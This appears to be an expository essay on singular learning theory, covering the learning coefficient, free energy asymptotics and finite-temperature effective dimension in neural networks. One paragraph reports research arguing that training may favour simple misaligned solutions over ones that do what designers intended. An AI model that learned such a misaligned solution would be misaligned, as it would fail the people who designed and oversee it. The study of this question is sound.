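# Asymptotic learning coefficients and finite-time effective dimension in neural networks

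## What is the learning coefficient, and which limit defines it?

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed since the late 1990s, is a branch of mathematical statistics that describes how models with redundant parameters learn from data. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, $\lambda$, which measures how quickly the set of nearly optimal parameters shrinks as the tolerated error decreases. It is defined in the limit where this error goes to zero or, equivalently, the amount of data goes to infinity. In a classical statistical model $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters, but in a neural network it can be much smaller, so researchers use it to measure how many parameters a network effectively has. Real networks train on finite data for a finite time, and how well $\lambda$ describes them is an open question.

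The weights of a network with $d$ parameters form a point $w$ in $d$-dimensional space. In this theory, the loss on one example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, which covers both cross-entropy and squared error. The average loss over $n$ training examples is the training loss $L_n(w)$, and the average over the distribution they are drawn from is the population loss $L(w)$. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ is a property of $L$, although training uses only $L_n$. If $w_0$ minimizes $L$, then $K(w) = L(w) - L(w_0)$ is the excess loss at $w$.

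The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues $h_i$, the curvatures, measure how sharply the loss curves along $d$ perpendicular directions around a minimum. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) calls a problem regular if a single parameter minimises the population loss and every curvature there is positive, so the loss is bowl-shaped around the minimum. Otherwise, the problem is singular.

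One reason neural networks are singular is that their weights can be rescaled without changing the function they compute. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, point out that in feedforward ReLU networks the Hessian therefore has a zero eigenvalue at every optimal parameter. One could divide out this symmetry and return to classical statistics if the amount of freedom did not also vary from one solution to another. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a weight matrix with a column of zeros, where nothing downstream depends on the corresponding hidden unit, so the weights feeding that unit can take any value. A solution that leaves units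 unused has more of this freedom than one that uses them all, and $\lambda$ is a way of measuring the difference.

### Counting parameters by volume

Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the set of parameters whose excess loss is at most $\varepsilon$. For small $\varepsilon$ it follows a law of the form

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}(-\log\varepsilon)^{m-1},$$

where $c$ is a constant, $\lambda$ is a positive rational number and $m$, the multiplicity, is a whole number between 1 and $d$. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, derives this law and also gives $\lambda$ directly as the limit of $\log V(\varepsilon)/\log\varepsilon$ as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. Algebraic geometers know the same number as the real log canonical threshold. There is a reading in bits, too: when $m = 1$, halving an already small tolerance shrinks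 the volume by a factor $2^{\lambda}$, so, as Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) put it in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, $\lambda$ is the number of extra bits one needs to specify a parameter whose error is half as large.

Three small losses show what the exponent picks up.

- $K(u) = u^2$. The condition $u^2 \le \varepsilon$ means $|u| \le \varepsilon^{1/2}$, an interval of length $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$. So $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 1$.
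- $K(u) = u^4$. Now $|u| \le \varepsilon^{1/4}$, the length is $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$, and $\lambda = 1/4$. At a tolerance of $10^{-8}$ this interval is a hundred times as long as the one for $u^2$.
- $K(u,v) = u^2v^2$ on the square where both coordinates run from $-1$ to $1$. The loss is zero on both axes, which cross at the origin. The region $|uv| \le \varepsilon^{1/2}$ has area $4\varepsilon^{1/2} + 2\varepsilon^{1/2}\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The second term wins as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, which gives $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$.

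The loss $u^4$ depends on $u$, but its second derivative at zero is zero, so counting positive curvatures there would give no effective parameters. The introductory essay *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* uses cases of this kind to argue that the volume exponent $\lambda$ is the right generalisation of dimension, with $2\lambda$ replacing the parameter count. This gives $u^4$ an effective dimension of $1/2$.

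For a regular model, the calculation for $u^2$ extends to $d$ dimensions. Near the minimum, $K$ is approximately $\tfrac12\sum_i h_i w_i^2$, so the set of nearly optimal parameters is an ellipsoid with half-axes $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/h_i}$. Its volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}/\sqrt{h_1 h_2\cdots h_d}$, which gives $\lambda = d/2$ and $m = 1$. If the loss curves along only $d'$ directions and is exactly flat along the others, the same calculation gives $\lambda = d'/2$. The curvatures affect only the constant factor in the volume, so a direction adds one half to $\lambda$ whether its curvature is $10^{-6}$ or $10^{6}$, and adds nothing only if it is exactly flat. At any finite resolution, this count is questionable for sloppy directions, along which the loss changes too little to matter.

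Most singular losses are not sums of squares in any coordinates. But for any analytic excess loss (one that equals its own power series near each point), the theorem on resolution of singularities, which Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, guarantees a change of variables that turns the loss, piece by piece, into a product $u_1^{2k_1}u_2^{2k_2}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}$. The change of variables also distorts volume, by a factor that behaves like $|u_1^{a_1}\cdots u_d^{a_d}|$. Then $\lambda$ is the smallest of the ratios $(a_j+1)/(2k_j)$ over all the pieces, and $m$ is the largest number of coordinates that tie for that smallest ratio in one piece. The three cases above need no change of variables, so every $a_j$ is zero and the exponents give $\lambda$ and $m$ directly.

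Watanabe works through a less trivial example, a neural network with three parameters and excess loss $(ab+c)^2 + a^2b^4$, and finds $\lambda = 3/4$. This is less than half the parameter count, $3/2$, but more than half the number of positive curvatures at the origin, which is $1/2$ because the loss curves only in the $c$ direction there.

### The free energy formula

The volume exponent matters to learning because of Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior $\varphi(w)$, a probability density over parameters, and after seeing $n$ examples holds the posterior

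$$p(w) \propto \varphi(w)\,e^{-n\beta L_n(w)}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is Bayes' rule. The product $t = n\beta$ is the inverse temperature. A larger $t$ penalises loss more heavily, and as $\beta$ goes to infinity all the probability concentrates on the best-fitting parameters. The vocabulary comes from physics, and the match is exact. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (Watanabe, 2024) treats the total loss $nL_n$ as the energy and the posterior as the equilibrium state.

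The free energy is minus the logarithm of the posterior's normalising constant at $\beta = 1$:

$$F_n = -\log\int e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

It is low when a lot of prior probability sits on parameters that fit the data well. Watanabe's central theorem gives its behaviour as $n$ grows:

$$F_n = nL_n(w_0) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ stands for a random remainder that stays bounded as $n$ goes to infinity.

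A rough argument shows where the terms come from. Factoring out $e^{-nL_n(w_0)}$ gives the first term and leaves, up to sampling noise, the integral of $e^{-nK(w)}$. A parameter contributes noticeably to this integral only if its excess loss $K(w)$ is below about $1/n$. The integral is therefore roughly the volume $V(1/n)$, which is $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$ up to a constant factor, and minus the logarithm of that is $\lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n$. A data set of size $n$ thus resolves differences in loss down to about $1/n$, so the limit of infinite data in the theorem is the same as the limit of zero tolerance in the definition of $\lambda$.

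For a regular model the formula becomes $nL_n(w_0) + \tfrac{d}{2}\log n$ plus a bounded term. This is the Bayesian information criterion, used since 1978 to penalise models for their number of parameters. In the singular version, $\lambda$ replaces $d/2$. The coefficient also determines the expected error on new data of the Bayesian predictor, which averages over the whole posterior. That error is $\lambda/n$ to leading order. A trained network is a single parameter, however, and Murfet and colleagues stress that this result does not carry over to a single best-fitting parameter, whose error also falls like a constant over $n$ but with a constant that is generally larger than $\lambda$ in singular models.

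### One region against another

Comparing different solutions requires a $\lambda$ for each, so Lau and colleagues define a local learning coefficient (LLC) at a parameter $w^*$. They take a ball around $w^*$ small enough that no point in it has lower population loss, and measure how quickly the volume of nearly-as-good parameters in the ball shrinks as the allowed excess loss goes to zero. The formula is the same, except that $K$ is now the loss minus the loss at $w^*$. The global $\lambda$ is the smallest LLC among the optimal parameters.

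The loss $u^2v^4$, for example, is zero on both axes. The local coefficient is $1/4$ at any point on the axis $v = 0$, and $1/2$ on the axis $u = 0$ away from the origin. All these points fit equally well, but those on $v = 0$ have more low-loss volume around them. The ball has to be small because a ball around a point on $u = 0$ that reaches the origin includes part of the axis $v = 0$, and the exponent drops to $1/4$. Lau and colleagues therefore require, for the local free energy formula, that $w^*$ be at least as degenerate as any other minimiser in its ball.

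They also prove that the LLC does not change under a smooth, invertible change of variables. Curvature-based measures lack this property, since rescaling a weight changes the curvature without changing the network's behaviour. The proof requires taking the limit, because the volume $V(\varepsilon)$ at any particular tolerance depends on the coordinates. Replacing $\lambda$ with a count at finite resolution therefore loses the invariance.

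Now take two regions, $A$ and $B$, each around its own minimum. Ignoring multiplicities and bounded terms, the logarithm of the posterior odds of $A$ against $B$ is

$$n\,(L_B - L_A) + (\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\log n.$$

If the two losses are equal, only the second part is left, and *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) concludes that the basin with the smaller coefficient gains posterior probability as $n$ grows. The odds in its favour grow like $n$ to the power of the difference in $\lambda$.

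When the losses differ, the posterior depends on both fit and complexity. Suppose that $A$ has $\lambda = 10$ and $B$ has $\lambda = 20$, and that $B$'s loss is lower by 0.001 per example. At ten thousand examples, $B$'s better fit raises its log-odds by 10 and its higher complexity lowers them by 92, so nearly all the probability is on $A$. At a million examples, the fit raises them by 1,000 and the complexity lowers them by 138, so nearly all the probability is on $B$. The two effects balance at about 117,000 examples. Bayesian learning in singular models can therefore jump from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the result to reinforcement learning, with regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) in place of loss.

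### What the formula assumes

Four conditions carry most of the weight, and ordinary training treats them differently.

- The number of parameters $d$ stays fixed while the data grow. Any one network satisfies this, but the comfort is small. In the regular case the bounded remainder contains $\tfrac12\log h_i$ for each direction, a sum of $d$ terms. It is constant in $n$, and with billions of parameters it can still be enormous next to $\log n$.
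- The sample size $n$ goes to infinity. Training always breaks this one. The theorem gives no sample size beyond which the leading terms suffice.
- The parameter is a draw from the posterior. Training breaks this as well. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, follows noisy estimates of the downhill direction computed from small batches of examples, and nothing guarantees that it visits regions in proportion to their posterior probability.
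- The point under study minimises the population loss, at least locally. Training works on the training loss and usually stops before reaching a minimum even of that. At a saddle point, where some directions still lead downhill, the definition fails outright, as Levine notes, because the volume of parameters that do at least nearly as well does not shrink to zero.

The proofs also assume that the loss is analytic, which ReLU networks violate at their kinks, and that the parameter space is bounded. They further require the variability of the log-likelihood ratio between an optimal parameter and any other to be at most a constant multiple of its mean. This holds automatically if some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable this assumption is for real data, though they add that the technical conditions are sufficient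 and not always necessary. These gaps look less serious than the Bayesian one.

Singular learning theory concerns large-sample behaviour and the population loss, whereas SGD runs on the loss of one fixed sample, where the natural limit is a small learning rate. Larsson (2026) describes this mismatch in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* and treats connecting the two rigorously as an open problem. Daniel Murfet, who has led much of the work on applying the theory to deep learning, said in a 2024 AXRP interview, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, that the move from Bayesian updating to SGD is "not a theoretically justified step". In practice, researchers treat the neighbourhood of each parameter along a training run as a small Bayesian model of its own. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from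 Physical Data*, present this as a proposal with empirical support, and estimators of the local learning coefficient (LLC) rely on this approach.

Much reasoning about AI safety relies on the proposal. *Patterning* (2026) states that Bayesian inference favours simpler solutions, with simplicity measured by the local learning coefficient. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) apply this principle to alignment. They argue that when a simple, misaligned solution competes with a complex one that does what the designers intended, the posterior can favour the misaligned one over a range of sample sizes, even when its loss is higher. To extend this to training, they hypothesise that SGD at a given step favours solutions much as the posterior does at some sample size that grows with the number of steps. If $\lambda$ does not describe networks whose training stops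 early on finite data, the argument loses its measure of which solution is simpler.

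## When does a nearly flat direction count as flat?

In the limit that defines $\lambda$, every curved direction counts equally. At a finite amount of data, a slightly curved direction may hardly count at all. To measure the difference, take samples from the distribution

$$p_t(w) \propto \varphi(w)\,e^{-tK(w)},$$

where $K$ is the excess loss, $t = n\beta$ is the inverse temperature, and $\varphi$ is the prior or any other weighting that keeps the samples near the solution of interest. The finite-scale coefficient is the inverse temperature times the average excess loss of these samples:

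$$\lambda(t) = t\,\mathbb{E}_t[K(w)].$$

### The slope of the free energy

Let $Z(t) = \int \varphi(w)e^{-tK(w)}\,dw$ and $F(t) = -\log Z(t)$. This is the free energy of the previous section with the best attainable loss subtracted and sampling noise ignored. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \frac{1}{Z(t)}\int K(w)\,\varphi(w)\,e^{-tK(w)}\,dw = \mathbb{E}_t[K],$$

and multiplying by $t$ turns the derivative in $t$ into a derivative in $\log t$:

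$$\frac{dF}{d\log t} = \lambda(t).$$

$\lambda(t)$ is the slope of the free energy with respect to $\log t$. For large $t$ the free energy is $\lambda\log t - (m-1)\log\log t$ plus a constant, so the slope tends to $\lambda$.

The regular case is known in physics as the equipartition theorem, where each degree of freedom with a quadratic energy has an average energy of $1/(2t)$ at temperature $1/t$. In *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, LaMont and Wiggins (2017) treat sample size as inverse temperature and recover the statistical counterpart, an error of $\lambda/n$ on new data, or $1/(2n)$ per parameter for a regular model. They explain the unusually good predictions of some large models by analogy with "freeze-out" in physics, where a degree of freedom stops contributing to the heat capacity outside some range of temperatures.

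Even without small curvatures, $\lambda(t)$ can approach its limit slowly. For the loss $u^2v^2$ on the square from the previous section, the integral gives $\lambda(t) \approx \tfrac12 - 1/(\log t + 1.96)$, which is 0.44 at $t = 10^6$ and only 0.47 at $t = 10^{12}$. The whole shortfall from $\tfrac12$ is due to the multiplicity, $m = 2$.

### A threshold for curvature

For a quadratic loss one can compute $\lambda(t)$ exactly. Take $K(w) = \tfrac12\sum_i h_i w_i^2$, with the solution at the origin, and let $\varphi$ be the tether $e^{-\gamma\|w\|^2/2}$. The samples then follow a separate Gaussian in each direction, with variance $1/(th_i+\gamma)$. Direction $i$ contributes $\tfrac12 h_i$ times this variance to the average excess loss, so

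$$\lambda(t) = \frac12\sum_i \frac{t h_i}{t h_i + \gamma}.$$

Each term lies between 0 and $\tfrac12$ and reaches half its maximum when the curvature $h_i$ equals $\gamma/t$. It is at 9% of the maximum at a tenth of that curvature, and at 91% at ten times that curvature. So a direction counts roughly once its curvature exceeds $\gamma/t$, and $t$ must grow about a hundredfold to take a direction from hardly counting to counting almost fully. The term for an exactly flat direction is 0 at every $t$.

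There is a statistical reading of the same fraction. The tether alone would leave each direction with variance $1/\gamma$, and the loss reduces this to $1/(th_i+\gamma)$. The proportion of variance removed is $th_i/(th_i+\gamma)$. Summed over directions, without the factor of one half, this is the effective dimensionality that David MacKay used in 1992 to measure how many parameters of a Bayesian neural network the data had determined. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, revived it for deep learning. In their notation it is $N_{\text{eff}}(H,z) = \sum_i h_i/(h_i+z)$, where $H$ is the Hessian and $z$ the cutoff, so for a quadratic loss

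$$\lambda(t) = \tfrac12 N_{\text{eff}}(H,\gamma/t).$$

The cutoff has more than one origin. *Flatness After All?* (2025) uses the same sum under the name "soft rank", with $z$ equal to the weight decay coefficient, which sets how strongly training penalizes large weights. *Learning Capacity* (Chen, Chang and Chaudhari, 2023) uses a sharp version from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of a randomly perturbed network. This version counts the Hessian eigenvalues above $\epsilon/(2(N-1))$, where $N$ is the number of examples and $\epsilon$ is the inverse variance of the prior. That threshold matches $\gamma/t$ up to a factor of two. Stopping gradient descent at training time $\tau$ imposes a similar threshold, near $1/\tau$.

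All these thresholds depend on the scale of the weights. If one rescales a ReLU unit so that its incoming weights grow tenfold, the curvature along an incoming weight falls by a factor of 100, and that direction starts to count only at a $t$ 100 times larger. Maddox and colleagues therefore compare only networks with the same parameterisation. Rescaling would not change $\lambda(t)$ if one transformed the weighting $\varphi$ along with the weights. A tether with the same fixed strength in every direction breaks this invariance, because it fixes how far from the solution one looks in each direction.

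### A worked spectrum

Suppose a solution has 10 directions with $h = 1$, 100 with $h = 10^{-3}$ and 1,000 with $h = 10^{-6}$, and let $\gamma = 1$. The asymptotic coefficient is 555, half the number of directions. The contributions at three inverse temperatures are as follows.

| $t$ | 10 with $h=1$ | 100 with $h=10^{-3}$ | 1,000 with $h=10^{-6}$ | $\lambda(t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^2$ | 4.95 | 4.55 | 0.05 | 9.5 |
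| $10^5$ | 5.0 | 49.5 | 45.5 | 100 |
| $10^9$ | 5.0 | 50.0 | 499.5 | 554.5 |

With $\beta = 1$, $t$ is the number of examples. The coefficient is under 2% of its limit at a hundred examples and 18% at a hundred thousand. Nearly half of $\lambda(10^5) = 100$ comes from a thousand directions that each count for about 9% of their eventual weight, and the two steeper groups contain only 110 directions, so the value does not mean that 200 directions matter.

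The free energy itself converges later than its slope. With the tether normalised so that $F(0) = 0$, it is

$$F(t) = \frac12\sum_i\log\!\left(1+\frac{t h_i}{\gamma}\right).$$

At $t = 10^9$ this gives about 4,250. The asymptotic leading term, $555\log t$, is about 11,500, although $\lambda(t)$ is already within 0.1% of its limit. The difference is the "bounded" remainder of the asymptotic formula, which here contains $\tfrac12\log h_i$ for every sloppy direction and totals about $-7,250$. An accurate estimate of $\lambda$ can therefore still give a badly wrong estimate of the free energy.

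This matters when we compare two solutions. Let solution $A$ have 200 directions with $h = 1$, and let solution $B$ have 10 with $h = 1$ and 1,000 with $h = 10^{-6}$, with equal losses and $\gamma = 1$ for both. Asymptotically, $A$ is much simpler, with a coefficient of 100 compared with 505 for $B$. At $t = 10^4$, however, $\lambda(t)$ is about 10 for $B$ and still 100 for $A$. By the free energy formula, the posterior favours $B$ until $t \approx 2.4\times10^7$ examples, overwhelmingly for most of that range. Over that range, ranking the two solutions by their asymptotic coefficients would give the wrong prediction.

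### What the rank of the Hessian guarantees

The asymptotic theory has no room for such a threshold. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, prove that at any local minimum of an analytic population loss,

$$\operatorname{rank} H \le 2\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient there. The rank is the number of nonzero curvatures.

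The proof rests on a change of coordinates. Near the minimum, the splitting lemma of singularity theory rewrites the excess loss as a sum of squares in $r = \operatorname{rank} H$ directions plus a remainder that depends only on the other $d-r$ and has no quadratic part. The squares contribute $r/2$, the remainder cannot contribute a negative amount, and $\lambda$ does not change under smooth changes of coordinates. The same decomposition limits $\lambda$ from above. At a minimum the remainder cannot start with a cubic term, since a cubic would go negative on one side, so it grows no faster than the fourth power of the distance. A quartic direction adds $1/4$, so

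$$\frac r2 \le \lambda \le \frac r2 + \frac{d-r}{4}.$$

Muta and Imaizumi also note that MacKay's effective dimension never exceeds the rank. For a purely quadratic loss, this means $\lambda(t) \le \lambda$ at every $t$, so the finite-scale coefficient approaches its limit from below. The lower bound from the rank applies only to the limit, and in the worked spectrum $\lambda(t)$ is below it by a factor of nearly sixty at $t = 100$.

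Adding a quartic term changes where the threshold falls. Consider one direction with loss

$$K(w) = a w^2 + w^4, \qquad a > 0,$$

and no tether. Substituting $w = t^{-1/4}x$ turns $tK$ into $a\sqrt t\,x^2 + x^4$, so $\lambda(t)$ depends only on the combination $a\sqrt t$. While $t$ is far below $1/a^2$, the quartic term dominates and $\lambda(t)$ is about $1/4$. Far above $1/a^2$ the quadratic term dominates and it is about $1/2$. The change is gradual: $\lambda(t)$ is 0.27 at one hundredth of $1/a^2$, 0.37 at $1/a^2$ and 0.49 at a hundred times that. For $a = 10^{-3}$ the crossover sits at a million, and the full passage takes $t$ from ten thousand to a hundred million.

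The quadratic formula would underestimate $\lambda(t)$ for this direction at small $t$ and overestimate it at large $t$. The curvature is $h = 2a = 0.002$, so with $\gamma = 1$ the formula gives 0.05 at $t = 50$, $1/4$ at $t = 500$ and 0.50 at $t = 10^5$. The true value is higher than 0.05 at $t = 50$ because the quartic term already constrains the weight there. The quartic term still dominates at $t = 10^5$, where the true value is below 0.3. Curvatures alone therefore do not determine $\lambda(t)$, even at a minimum where all of them are positive.

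$\lambda(t)$ can also fall. The loss $w^4/(1+w^2)$ behaves like $w^2$ far from the origin and like $w^4$ close to it, so with a broad enough weighting $\lambda(t)$ starts near $1/2$ and falls to $1/4$. A finite-scale measurement can therefore overstate the asymptotic coefficient as well as understate it.

### Sloppy spectra

The worked spectrum has three clearly separated groups of eigenvalues, but many models have no such groups. The term "sloppy" comes from systems biology, where researchers fitted large systems of differential equations to data on protein and gene regulation and found that parameters could vary by orders of magnitude with almost no effect on the fit. In a sloppy model, successive eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix fall by a roughly constant factor (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025, *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*). This matrix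 measures how strongly the model's predicted probabilities respond to small changes in its parameters, and it equals the Hessian of the population loss wherever the model reproduces the true distribution.

If successive curvatures fall by a factor $e^{-c}$, starting from 1, they spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and the number above $1/t$ is about $(\log t)/c$. With $\gamma = 1$ this gives

$$\lambda(t) \approx \frac{\log t}{2c}$$

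until $t$ reaches the inverse of the smallest curvature. A thousand directions spread evenly between $1$ and $10^{-12}$ add about 42 to $\lambda(t)$ with every tenfold increase in $t$, all the way to $t = 10^{12}$. In that range the free energy grows like $(\log t)^2$, so no single coefficient times $\log t$ describes it.

Power laws behave differently again. Let $h_i = i^{-2}$ for $i = 1,\dots,d$, with $\gamma = 1$. Replacing the sum by an integral gives

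$$\lambda(t) = \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{t}{t+i^2} \approx \frac12\int_0^\infty\frac{t}{t+x^2}\,dx = \frac{\pi}{4}\sqrt t,$$

as long as $t$ is well below $d^2$. There is no plateau before then. With a million parameters, $\lambda(t)$ is about 785 at a million examples, against a limit of 500,000, and even at $t = d^2 = 10^{12}$ it has reached only 79% of the limit. More generally, curvatures $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$ make $\lambda(t)$ grow like $t^{1/\alpha}$.

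The average excess loss is $\lambda(t)/t$, so a power-law spectrum also changes the rate of learning. With $h_i = i^{-2}$, the loss falls like $t^{-1/2}$ instead of the $1/t$ that a fixed coefficient would give, and the free energy grows like $\sqrt t$. On such a spectrum, the complexity penalty is far larger than logarithmic growth extrapolated from small samples, but far smaller than $\lambda\log t$ with the limiting $\lambda$.

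### Spectra of real networks

Whether small curvatures are exactly zero or merely small depends on details that a practitioner would hardly think of as affecting complexity. Couto, Mourão and colleagues (2025), in *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point*, show this with two-layer networks that learn to copy a fixed network of the same shape. They computed the Hessian of the population loss at the exact solution, for Gaussian inputs, and changed only the activation function. With 100 inputs and 100 hidden units, such a network has 10,100 weights. Their results give these counts of nonzero curvatures:

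- A linear activation leaves 100, because the network computes a linear function of its inputs and needs only 100 numbers to specify it.
- A quadratic activation leaves 5,150, the number of coefficients in a quadratic function of 100 inputs without a constant term.
- With the error function, a smooth S-shaped activation, all 10,100 are nonzero. Couto and colleagues found this numerically at every size they tried.

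The asymptotic coefficients are half of these, so the error-function network has $\lambda = 5,050$ and counts as a regular model with no degeneracy. But its spectrum has only 100 large eigenvalues, the same as the number of hidden units. The rest form a bulk near zero that moves closer to zero as the network grows. At moderate $t$ the network can therefore look about as simple as the linear one, and the asymptotic count becomes visible only at very large $t$.

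Trained networks generally have a few large eigenvalues and many near zero. Maddox and colleagues describe a gap between the two groups, and Mao and colleagues summarise earlier measurements in which most Hessian and Fisher eigenvalues are vanishingly small and symmetries make many exactly zero. A numerical eigenvalue routine cannot reliably distinguish the tiny eigenvalues from the zero ones, because rounding error in a large matrix hides the difference between $10^{-12}$ and zero. Any rank reported for a trained network therefore depends on a cutoff.

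Much of the spread in the Hessian's eigenvalues comes from the training data. In linear regression the Hessian is the correlation matrix of the inputs, and Mao and colleagues measured such matrices for CIFAR-10 images, features of WikiText text from a language model, and spectrograms of bird sounds. In all three, the eigenvalues cover a very wide range almost evenly on a logarithmic scale. For a linear model on such inputs, $\lambda(t)$ should climb steadily with $\log t$. Mao and colleagues also cite earlier work that closely ties the Hessian spectrum of deep networks to the input spectrum, and they argue that deep networks are sloppy more because of the task than because of any limit on what the network can express.

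Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, make the dependence explicit for linear networks of any width and depth. In classification with squared error, the sharpness of the solution depends directly on the share of examples in the most common class. Their predictions mostly held when they relaxed the assumptions one at a time and added nonlinearities. If class balance can change the curvatures, it can also change the $t$ at which directions start to count, even when the architecture stays the same.

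These measurements usually concern the training loss, whereas $\lambda$ depends on the population loss. Maddox and colleagues prove that in a linear model with $k$ parameters and only $n < k$ examples, at least $k-n$ directions keep exactly their prior variance. The training loss is flat along them because the sample is too small, and the population loss may curve steeply there. A zero eigenvalue of the training Hessian therefore does not show that the corresponding direction contributes nothing to the asymptotic coefficient. For a single-output linear model, the effective dimension of the training loss cannot exceed $n$, however low the temperature.

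Even so, a thresholded count seems to capture something useful about generalisation. In experiments by Maddox and colleagues, widening a ResNet-18 image classifier beyond the point where it fits the training data lowered both its test loss and its effective dimension, even though it added weights. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reports the same pattern for a ResNet and for a linear model on random features. The unthresholded rank would be unlikely to fall in this way, because it still counts directions that have become nearly flat.

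### Sweeping the temperature

If every $t$ gives a different count, one can measure the whole curve and study its shape. In 2025 Dmitry Vaintrob proposed doing this for trained networks, based on a simple picture set out in *the memorization generalization spectrum and learning*. In this picture, a network consists of circuits, parts that each supply independent evidence about the right answer. Each circuit reduces the logarithm of the error by some amount and has some complexity, which Vaintrob defines through the probability that a random program would implement it. A circuit's efficiency is the ratio of this reduction to its complexity.

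As the tolerated error shrinks, adding circuits from most to least efficient meets it with the least complexity. The extra complexity per unit of log error is the inverse of the efficiency of the circuit being added. This quantity corresponds to $\lambda(t)$, the slope of free energy against $\log t$. Circuits that memorise individual examples are the least efficient, so they come last. Raising the temperature of a trained network reverses the process, and noise destroys the least efficient circuits first.

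Circuits of similar efficiency would appear as a plateau in $\lambda(t)$. Its height would give their common inverse efficiency, and its length along the $\log t$ axis would give the total improvement in log loss from the group. Vaintrob's follow-up, *efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons*, derives experimental predictions from this picture, with modular addition as one test case. Modular addition is a favourable choice because the circuits that networks learn for it all have the same complexity.

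One reader objected that changing the temperature is the same as multiplying the loss by a constant, which leaves the local learning coefficient unchanged. The premise is right, and so is the conclusion in the limit. If $K$ becomes $cK$, the volume $V(\varepsilon)$ becomes $V(\varepsilon/c)$, which has the same exponent. At finite $t$, however,

$$\lambda_{cK}(t) = \lambda_K(ct).$$

Rescaling the loss shifts the curve along the $\log t$ axis without changing its shape. For example, multiplying the loss of the worked spectrum by 1,000 changes the measurement at $t = 100$ from 9.5 to 100. A sweep over temperatures measures the heights and lengths of plateaus, which rescaling leaves unchanged. Rescaling does change a measurement at one temperature, unless that measurement falls on a plateau.

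Finding the plateaus may be harder than the proposal suggests. The three groups of the worked spectrum lie a factor of 1,000 apart, and still $\lambda(t)$ has no flat stretch at 5, the value for the first group alone. Between $t = 30$ and $t = 100$ it climbs from 6.3 to 9.5, because 100 sloppier directions that each count a little add up. A related quantity does better. Plummer (2026), in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, works from the identity that the derivative of any average with respect to inverse temperature is a covariance with the log-likelihood. Applied to the excess loss, it gives $d\,\mathbb{E}_t[K]/dt = -\mathrm{Var}_t(K)$, and hence

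$$C(t) = t^2\,\mathrm{Var}_t(K) = \lambda(t) - \frac{d\lambda}{d\log t}.$$

This is the counterpart of heat capacity in physics, and LaMont and Wiggins named it the learning capacity. It equals $\lambda(t)$ wherever $\lambda(t)$ is constant. For a quadratic loss it squares each fraction,

$$C(t) = \frac12\sum_i\left(\frac{th_i}{th_i+\gamma}\right)^2,$$

so directions far below the threshold contribute much less. Over the same range, from $t = 30$ to $t = 100$, it moves only from 4.7 to 5.3. Anyone looking for groups should plot the variance of the loss as well as its mean.

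A plateau would still need interpreting. In the quadratic model, it marks a gap between two groups of curvatures, and its length measures how far apart they are. In Vaintrob's picture, the length measures how much one group of circuits improves the loss. We can't tell which interpretation is right from the curve $\lambda(t)$ alone. We would also have to check which behaviours the network loses as the temperature rises past the end of the plateau.

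Evidence from sweeps is limited so far. Plummer varied the temperature in a symmetric mixture of two Gaussians, a low-rank regression and an overparameterised neural network, and found sharp peaks in the fluctuations where the posterior reorganised. The models are small, but the results show that a sweep can locate a change in structure. Chen and colleagues varied the sample size rather than the temperature to estimate $C$ for a wide range of trained networks. For each of about 15 sizes, they trained 100 networks on resampled data, measured the held-out loss $U(N)$, and computed $C = -N^2\,dU/dN$. At the largest sizes, $C$ was a tiny fraction of the number of weights, about 2% for many networks. In most architectures $C$ levelled off at both small and large sample sizes, but in an all-convolutional network and a recurrent one it was still rising at the largest sizes.

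The levelling off is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chen and colleagues fitted the capacity with an S-shaped curve, which always has one rise and two flat ends. They first tried polynomials and report similar estimates, so the overall trend is not an artifact of the S-curve. But an S-curve would smooth over any intermediate plateaus, which Vaintrob's proposal requires. Their networks also came from ordinary training, which does not guarantee that they represent posterior samples. A comparison of the capacity with the thresholded count of Hessian eigenvalues gave mixed results. The two had the same order of magnitude, and the rank correlation between them across sample sizes was 0.99 for a fully connected network. For the small convolutional network LeNet, it was 0.2, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

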